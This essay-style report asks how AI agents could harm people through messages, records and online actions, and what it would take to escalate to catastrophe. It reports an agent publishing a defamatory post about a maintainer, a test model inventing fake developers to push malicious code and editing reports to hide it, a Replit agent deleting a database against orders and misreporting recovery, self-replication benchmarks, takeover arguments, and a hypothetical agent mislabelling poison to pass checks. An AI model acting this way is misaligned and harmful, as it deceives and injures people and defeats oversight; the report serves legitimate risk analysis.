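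Another security company, Frenos, tested how well ten models could plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans 89.5–92.9% of the time. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one did so 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. These differences matter because a developer can monitor or cut off users of its own service, but can't take back a downloaded model.

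The 90% figure exaggerates what the plans could achieve. Some left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish report based on Axios' coverage, puts the three most capable models' rate of complete success at 17.9–31.9%. Frenos says the study didn't show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

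An attacker can sometimes stop an industrial process without controlling it. In May 2021, criminals put ransomware on the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. Industrial systems are also sensitive to unexpected network traffic, as Yeniçağ notes, so even a failed attack can stop one. A clumsy agent on a plant's network might therefore do damage that a careful intruder would avoid.

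Attacks on this kind of equipment have become a practical problem in 2026. Help Net Security's October report on the Booz Allen test says that over the previous six months attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration in France, spoiling food and starting fires.

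Nobody has publicly attributed the American or British attacks to AI. Investigators might find it hard to tell whether AI was involved, because an agent that uses familiar methods can leave much the same traces in a plant's records as a person would. In Mexico, investigators learned how much of the work Claude had done because researchers recovered the attacker's files.

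## Can an AI agent seriously hurt someone with messages, posts and records alone?

An agent can send a message, publish a post or change a record without hiring anyone, buying anything or controlling a connected machine. How the text causes harm depends on who or what receives it. A threat frightens the victim directly, while a false accusation harms the victim through their employer or friends. If the text goes to another computer, such as one that calculates welfare payments, a wrong figure may cost somebody money before anyone has looked at it.

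### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Matplotlib's rules require a human who understands any new code, and Shambaugh had written up this small task so that beginners could learn from it. Willison noted that week that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh.

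Shambaugh reproduces parts of the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. It accused him by name of prejudice against AI, claimed he had acted out of insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. It later published an apology but left the original post up.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent's personality comes from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the post. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The operator claimed to have sent mostly five- to ten-word messages, such as "you respond,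 dont ask me", and not to have ordered the post or read it in advance.

The operator also released the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be an asshole. The file did not mention Shambaugh or revenge. Shambaugh thinks it was remarkably tame, since people usually have to work much harder to get a model to misbehave.

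This statement is weak evidence by itself, because the operator is anonymous and had a reason to play down their part. The activity log is stronger evidence. Shambaugh found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. No person was typing throughout, though somebody could have sent the agent one instruction in the eighth hour. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are the guesses of one careful person who is also the victim, but they fit the log.

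The attack persuaded some strangers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that included quotations he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* confirms that the quotations don't appear on his blog, and one of the Ars Technica writers took responsibility for them. A journalist using a different AI tool caused this harm, and checking the quotations against the blog would have prevented it.

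Shambaugh himself came to little harm. He first described the post as defamatory, but in a March interview with an actuaries' magazine, he said that he didn't think it was libellous and that it hadn't bothered him personally (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). It did bother him that other people might believe it. He knew from the start that the author was probably software, so he never feared that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' websites, and he could spend hours that same day writing a reply.

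The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can pick out a person, research them and attack them in public, probably without anyone telling it to, but it does little to show that such an attack can cause serious harm. A teacher facing an invented accusation about a pupil would be much worse off, and might not know that a machine had written it.

### Fake developers in a government test

Five months later, in the AI Security Institute (AISI) test runs described earlier, agents tried to deceive another volunteer maintainer, this time to get malicious code accepted. According to AISI, the 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet came from ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, so the rate for Mythos 5 alone was probably higher than 8%.

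The most serious sequence began when Mythos 5 looked for a way into the simulated system it was supposed to attack. It chose a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the target relies on. The software was a real open-source project. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted malicious code and invented several developers to press for its approval. One of these invented developers insisted that the code was safe, and another agreed. The agent signed one bug report in Danish because the maintainer spoke Danish.

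When the maintainer became suspicious, an agent posing as a developer replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The agent also edited one of its fake bug reports to hide what it had done, and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI was testing versions of the models that the public can't buy. They had internet access, their hacking safeguards were off, and the task rewarded breaking in. The activity started on 25 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing strange network traffic on 28 July. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says that AISI knows of no real-world harm. The report leaves open whether the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

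That last uncertainty matters a good deal for judging the model, but it made little difference to the maintainer, who had to deal with the messages either way. The fake developers are more worrying than MJ Rathbun's post in one respect. Rathbun's profile identified it as an agent, so Shambaugh could discount what it wrote. Someone who receives messages from what look like three colleagues has no such warning, and people reasonably give a complaint more weight when several others agree with it.

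### Extortion and stalking at scale

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, opens with a hypothetical case of cyber-extortion set in 2028. A criminal gang instructs an agent to extort cryptocurrency, and the agent finds a 16-year-old boy through an online chat group for cryptocurrency enthusiasts. Most elements of this scenario already exist.

To extort someone, an agent would first have to find a person with money or something to hide, then connect their online nickname to a real name, a school and a family. It would need a threat, which could be a stolen secret or a fabricated picture. It would then have to keep pressing the victim, answering pleas and excuses, until they paid or stopped replying. The research and the conversation make extortion slow for a human criminal, and both consist of reading and writing.

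A simple calculation shows why cheaper labour would matter. The criminal breaks even when:

share of victims who pay = cost per victim / average payment

Suppose blackmail victims who pay hand over $400 on average. If a human blackmailer's time costs $20 per victim, one victim in 20 has to pay for the scheme to break even. If an agent does the same work for 40 cents, one in a thousand is enough. These figures are made up, but they illustrate how a scheme too unreliable to be worth a person's time could become profitable. Many of the extra victims would never pay but would still get the threats.

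Sextortion, or extortion over intimate pictures, was driving people to suicide before AI agents could carry it out. The FBI said in January 2024 that American authorities had received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. The victims were mostly boys, and the FBI linked the schemes to at least 20 suicides. In many of these cases the blackmailer first had to persuade the victim to send a picture, a step that image generators make unnecessary. In February 2025, Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, killed himself after someone sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000, his parents told CBS News. His case is evidence of the harm that fabricated pictures can do, but nobody has suggested that an agent chose him or wrote the threats.

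The closest evidence for agents comes from the extortion of organisations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and had threatened to publish it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped choose which files to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the demands, and wrote the ransom notes. A person directed it, but with its help that one person did work that would normally take a team. Anthropic's account doesn't establish how many victims paid.

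Agents can also write convincing phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 101 volunteers. Software searched the internet for information on each person and wrote a message to match. About 54% of the people who received these emails clicked on the link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic scam email. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 people, and a click does not necessarily lead to a loss of money. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people can easily spot deceptive messages written by a machine.

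James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to years of cyberstalking a university professor. According to court documents reported by The Guardian, he gave chatbots her personal details and home address and had them pose as her and invite men to her house. Florence did the stalking, and the chatbots only answered people who wrote to them. But they could keep up these conversations while he slept, and the professor couldn't stop them by blocking him, because they were writing to strangers rather than to her.

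### False emergency calls

In swatting, someone falsely reports a violent emergency at another person's address so that armed police will go there. The caller needs only a phone line and a believable story.

On 28 December 2017, Tyler Barriss phoned the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and claimed that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. Another man had asked him to make the call after a quarrel over a video game, and the intended victim had given them an address where he no longer lived. Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the game, came to the door to see why police were outside, and an officer shot him dead. Barriss pleaded guilty and received a 20-year sentence.

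Finch's death shows that a person hundreds of miles away can cause a death with words alone. Barriss acted through the police. He didn't have to find, pay or persuade them the way an agent has to with a worker on RentAHuman, because responding to emergencies is their job. They also had only minutes to decide whether his story was true.

In 2023 the news site Motherboard reported that a swatting service called Torswats was making its calls in a computer-generated voice. The person behind it, a California teenager named Alan Filion, pleaded guilty in 2024 to making interstate threats, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Prosecutors attributed more than 375 swatting and threat calls to him. Filion chose the targets and wrote the stories himself, but an AI agent with a phone line could do both. Andon Labs' agent Luna has already held phone conversations, interviewing job applicants.

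An agent attempting this would face some obstacles. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and an emergency dispatcher may notice that a call has come through an internet phone service from another state. Barriss avoided the second obstacle by calling Wichita's city hall, which transferred him to emergency dispatch. Some police forces, including Seattle's since 2018, let people who fear swatting attach a warning to their address. This helps only people who expect an attack, and Finch had no reason to expect one.

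### Chatbots and vulnerable users

The chatbots in the next cases only replied to people who had chosen to talk to them and could not contact anyone else, so they were not agents acting on the internet. The cases are still relevant because they concern how a model's text may affect a reader over weeks or months.

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842 and two other offences, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

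In *R v Chail*, a Replika chatbot encouraged a man's existing plan to kill the Queen. Chail was mentally ill, and earlier that year, before he had the app, he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. Some accounts say the chatbot sent him to kill her, which overstates its role. The court was sentencing Chail, so it made no finding about whether Replika's maker was liable.

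Families suing over suicides have alleged a more direct role for chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the characters and that the company had designed its product carelessly. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true without deciding whether they are. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several other families' cases, without any court having found that the chatbot caused a death.

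Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken the terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on the chat logs, but it is hard to establish what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT. Other families have since made similar allegations against the company.

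If the families are right, a model can contribute to a death through text alone, without any goal of hurting the reader. It would still be hard to predict from these cases what an agent could do to a stranger. Setzer and Raine chose to return to the chatbots day after day. An agent that needed a stranger's trust would have to earn it, as a romance fraudster does. But an agent could make the first contact, and it could also write to the victim's friends.

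### Changing a record

People rarely see the records that determine what they are owed. Someone can lose a benefit, a licence or a good credit rating because of a wrong entry, even if no one has sent them a cruel message.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example, and it involved no AI agent. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government looked for people who had received too much in welfare by comparing what they had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a full year. The program filled the gap by averaging:

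assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Take a woman who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits. The program would divide A$13,000 by 26 and assume that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had earned nothing. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The debt would be:

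13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

She would actually owe nothing. But the government told people in her position to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and treated the averaged figure as correct if they couldn't. It could also collect the money without their agreement. It took the tax refund of Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, before conceding in the Federal Court in November 2019 that her debt had no proper legal basis.

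In 2021, the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

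Robodebt used a one-line calculation to deprive hundreds of thousands of people of money they were entitled to. The program needed no intelligence. It was harmful because it had authority behind it, since officials had decided to use the method and kept using it after complaints and legal warnings. An agent that wrote the same false figure in its own document would have no effect. To do similar damage, it would need permission to change a government's or bank's records, or would have to break in.

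Organisations give agents this kind of access, and the agents make mistakes with it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an American investor who was trying it out. He had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore them, but he got them back, and nobody lost a legal right. If the database had listed people with a hospital appointment or permission to stay in a country, the deletion could have done more harm before anyone noticed it.

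A deliberate change to a record would probably be harder to find than a deletion. An empty database stops working and someone investigates, but a benefits system with one altered birth date keeps running. The person affected may get a refusal letter with no explanation, and the clerk who takes her call will see the same wrong record.

### Can victims just ignore it?

One objection to treating any of this as serious harm is that words on a screen don't physically injure anyone, and a person who blocks the sender or never reads the post is no worse off. This objection has some merit. Shambaugh was largely unhurt because he knew what he was dealing with, and the maintainer in AISI's test stopped the attack by saying no. If agents make abuse common, people may also learn to pay less attention to anonymous accusations.

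The evidence suggests that online abuse seriously hurts many victims. *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John et al., 2018) combined studies covering more than 150,000 people under 25. Victims of cyberbullying had about 2.4 times the odds of harming themselves and 2.6 times the odds of attempting suicide, compared with those who hadn't been cyberbullied. Most such studies don't establish whether the bullying came first, and young people who are already unhappy may be bullied more, so part of the difference may have another cause. The suicides that the FBI linked to sextortion are fewer, but they are stronger evidence that online abuse can lead to death because the threats came shortly before the deaths.

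Blocking the sender also fails when the abuse reaches somebody else. A woman who closes her account can't stop a man who has already read her address there from coming to her door. In a 2020 survey of journalists by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 20% of the women said they had suffered offline attacks or abuse connected with online violence. Respondents chose to take part, so the share among all women journalists may be lower.

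People can't always protect themselves by ignoring messages. Andrew Finch never received one. Ignoring a Robodebt letter was about the worst thing an Australian who received one could do, because the government then relied on the averaged income and sent a bill.

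## How large could the harm become while agents have no bodies?

Robodebt hurt more people than any other case so far, and it needed a government to run it. Ransomware has probably killed more people than Robodebt, including dozens of American hospital patients. Neither shows that digital-only agents could cause a catastrophe. People who believe they could are mostly thinking of AI that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence for their view is indirect.

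### The case that a few helpers would be enough

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would by default lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligence might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This matters for the scale of harm because a disease spreads by itself. The number of helpers doesn't have to grow with the number of victims, whereas Wagner's handlers would have needed somebody to light every fire.

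Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to find human helpers easily. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered people less, many users demanded the old one back, and GPT-4o had won their support without trying to. OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. These users were attached to GPT-4o, but complaining to a company takes almost no effort, and their complaints only delayed the model's retirement.

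AIs might also make up for a lack of genius by working in large numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could work day and night towards one goal. His figure depends on a guess about how much computing power such an AI would need. But large groups of agents already exist, such as the 1,200 or so in the Hugging Face incident.

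The book also tells a story of how the disaster might happen, though only as an example, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a background in computer science, finds such stories unrealistic. His Understanding AI article, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, opens with a film about Alan Turing that irritated him by dumbing down the technical work of code-breaking.

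### Permits, rockets and suspicious workers

Lee made his main objection in *Why I'm Not Worried About AI Taking Over the World*, a 2023 post in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He grants that intelligence helps, but argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, so the AI would also need people to keep it running.

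When a reader pointed him to Karnofsky's essay, Lee replied with a thought experiment in which an AI has a trillion dollars and the online equivalent of a million workers, and wants to build an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers will figure out what they are building, and some of them will tell the government. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce guns, but Lee thinks a global war would require heavier equipment.

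He also doubts that fast thinking speeds up physical work very much. Discussing a later essay with readers of Understanding AI, he agreed that a million AIs could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Put as a formula:

shortest time = physical time + desk time / speed-up

If a project takes eight months of desk work and four months of building, an AI that does the desk work 100 times faster will shorten the project from twelve months to just over four, which is only about three times faster.

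Lee argued that better simulations would reduce the number of physical tests but never remove the need for them. Only a physical test can check a simulation's simplifying assumptions, and a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its description. One reader replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes collapse, because they have good models of how buildings behave. The skyscraper example is strongest for familiar kinds of project, because an AI designing an unfamiliar weapon would have much less past data.

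Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows. Much useful knowledge is tacit, acquired by practice and impossible to write down fully, so AI would have to learn it in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with anything consequential.

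### Would an AI need to hide?

The best reply to Lee's factory example is that an AI might not have to build anything secretly. One of his readers imagined a rogue AI taking over the software of an Amazon warehouse, whose workers already pack whatever the computer tells them to. Someone who appears to be Lee answered that this was a good example, but couldn't see how the AI would get from there to taking over the world.

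Companies and governments might also hand over what the AI needs because they expect to benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects terrible consequences by default. But he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that once AI in data centres matches human abilities, the main bottleneck is physical bodies and infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, governments help remove this bottleneck by letting AI direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories, because they fear falling behind a rival country.

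Lee accepts part of this. He thinks it "totally plausible" that putting AI in charge of everything would end badly if it turned against people, and he would keep it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. This narrows the disagreement. All of Lee's obstacles apply to an agent that starts with nothing and has to work in secret, but few apply to one that already runs factories with their owners' permission. Whether agents get that much control depends heavily on how cautious the owners are.

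Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will trust AI gradually has a similar weakness. An AI might behave well in small jobs because it recognises that people are testing it. Agents can also gain access that nobody decided to give them, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Lee, who argued that an AI has no friends and can't meet anyone face to face. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person online. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debater in about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests,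 which is closer to what a takeover would require.

### Disasters short of a takeover

Much of this argument is about conquest or extinction, but a catastrophe can be far smaller. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

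CrowdStrike had no hostile intent and didn't have to persuade anyone, because its customers' machines installed the update automatically. Lee's obstacles, permits and suspicious workers, would not stop an agent that used this route. The case is strong evidence that an online action can spread faster than people can stop it, but much weaker evidence that one could kill thousands, since most of the harm was delay and expense. To kill that many, an agent would need similar reach into systems that keep people alive. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial attack in three of ten runs, but that attack involved only one site.

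### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the argument about laboratory assistants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work.

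The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

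The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

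Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, but other results fit badly with that idea. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet even the group without AI did much better at it than expected. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could correct those mistakes even if its users' lab skills didn't improve.

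The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. It was also a weak test of Yudkowsky and Soares' scenario, in which the assistants could be trained biologists and the AI would be far more capable than any model from 2025. The participants in the trial chose what to ask, whereas an agent might direct the whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

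The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a rough historical test of what money and loyal helpers can do without AI. It had thousands of members, great wealth and several trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands, but the cult had wanted to do far more harm. Its failures support Lee's view that willing people and money aren't enough, though they don't show how much better the same people would have done with expert advice.

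### Can an agent copy itself?

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a simulation game in which the players unplugged every AI server in the world but concluded that they had still lost, because a copy of the AI had already escaped and was hiding on a few other computers. The game is evidence only of what its players believed, but their conclusion depends on an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers, which researchers can test.

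In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. It divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. In 15 of the 20 groups, it had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries. When AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

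AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, reported success rates above 60% for two newer models. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Today's models are considerably more capable than those, so the reassuring findings may be out of date.

A high score on separate tasks doesn't mean an agent could do them all in sequence. A stolen copy of a large model needs expensive hardware, and a cloud company will switch it off if nobody pays the bill. If the copying worked, the agent would be harder to shut down and could do more desk work at once, but it would still have to find a person or machine to do anything physical.

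### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, measures agents by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

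The January figures imply that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later changed its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and other estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At either rate, agents would soon be able to complete tasks that take people much longer than a day. However, METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear right answer, and they include no officials or nervous accomplices who could interrupt the work.

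A horizon of 16 hours is also less than it sounds, because the agent fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. Then:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / time horizon)

With a 16-hour horizon, the chance of finishing a 160-hour task, about four working weeks, is 0.5¹⁰, or roughly one in a thousand. If the horizon doubled every four months, that chance would reach 50% in a little over a year. The model may underestimate success on long tasks, because an agent that notices its own mistakes can recover from them, but it may overestimate success at crimes, since one mistake can bring in the police.

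### What past incidents can tell us

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied how AI has caused harm so far, using the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,200 reports of harm or near misses. In a random sample of 200, she linked 89 to an AI failure, such as an error or biased output. Other incidents came from misuse, attacks on AI systems, systems designed to do harm, people who failed to catch an error, or what she calls integration harm, in which the AI worked as intended but in the wrong setting.

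In several of her examples, an institution acted on the results of simple software. One program checked recordings of an English test for British visa applicants to find people who had sat it for someone else, and flagged 97% of them as suspicious. Staff still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. In Chicago, a system that listens for gunfire sent police out about 70 times a day, which slowed their response to emergency calls.

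Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Simple systems used badly are therefore worth worrying about, but the finding is a poor reason to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares, because no record of past incidents can include a superintelligence.

The database can't show how often AI causes harm either. That would require:

rate = harmful incidents / all uses

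Nobody has a full count of the incidents. The entries depend on journalists, who tend to report striking cases, and a single entry may cover many separate harms. The database doesn't record how often AI is used, so if the number of entries doubled in a year, AI might have become more dangerous, or people might have used it twice as much. The 89 cases also don't mean that AI fails 45% of the time, since the sample includes only cases where something went wrong or nearly did.

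### When a plan depends on many people

Lee's point about suspicious workers can be made more exact. Suppose a plan needs n people, each complies with probability p, and their decisions are independent, meaning that one person's choice tells us nothing about another's. Then:

chance that one attempt succeeds = pⁿ

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ

With p set at 80%, the results are:

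| People who must comply | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% | 69% |

The 80% figure is invented and probably too high for a request from a stranger. On RentAHuman, requesters filled only about 2.4% of the places they advertised, although many may have changed their minds about hiring.

When someone refuses, an agent can ask another person instead of starting over. If it can ask up to three people for each of the 20 jobs, it has a 99.2% chance of filling any one job and about an 85% chance of filling them all. It would need to ask only about 25 people on average. Refusals alone are therefore weak protection against an agent that keeps asking and has plenty of candidates.

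Reports to the police are much better protection. If a quarter of those who refuse also report the request, and a single report ends the plan, the 85% falls to about 28%, and the agent may not get another chance.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that people comply independently, since they may all hear the same cover story. Suppose the story is equally likely to be convincing, so that everyone complies, or weak, so that each person complies with probability 60%. Average compliance is still 80%, but a plan that needs ten people now succeeds about 50% of the time on the first attempt, instead of 11%. Ten attempts with the same story raise this only to 53%, compared with 68% if people complied independently. If people tend to be fooled together, the first attempt is therefore more likely to succeed, and repeated attempts add less.

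### If robots replace the helpers

Robots would reduce the number of people an AI has to convince in order to cause physical harm. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, calls the need to convince a human a bottleneck. A robot could gather the parts of a weapon, assemble them and put the weapon in place without human help. The institute exists to promote research on this danger, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but the reasoning is sound if robots become capable enough.

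Its main example is less convincing. In a case now in court, Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He waited, no truck came, and he went home. The Physical AI Safety Institute writes that the human bottleneck would not have stopped a robot. But by this account the man went to the airport as instructed, and the plan failed because no truck came, which would have stopped a robot too.

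Robots still handle objects poorly in unfamiliar places. The institute thinks today's leading AI systems could more easily get a person to do a physical job than control a robot well enough to do it.

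## Who is legally responsible when the harm passes through a person, a seller or a machine?

Suppose Ruth is clearing out her late father's shed and asks an AI agent to sell everything in it for as much as it can get. She photographs the shelves and gives the agent access to an online marketplace. One tin has a label too faded for her to read. The agent enlarges the photograph and identifies a weedkiller that the government banned years ago because small amounts can kill. The agent writes in its log that the marketplace would reject the tin under its real name, so it lists the tin as patio cleaner. It then hires Sam, a courier from a gig website, to deliver it. The buyer spills some on his hands, falls ill and dies.

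Ruth's goal was lawful, and Sam thought he was delivering patio cleaner. Both criminal and civil law could apply to them. To convict someone of a serious offence, the prosecution usually has to prove a guilty mind (such as intention, knowledge or recklessness) as well as a prohibited act. Civil law makes one party compensate another, and often requires only carelessness or a defective product. Someone may therefore be innocent of any crime and still owe the buyer's family money.

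### The courier

Sam performed the last physical step, but he probably committed no serious crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines cases like his, mostly under English law. An innocent agent is a person who carries out the physical act of a crime without knowing it is a crime. In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child. Archer, who had helped him plan to poison his wife, was not convicted over the child's death because he had not agreed to that killing.

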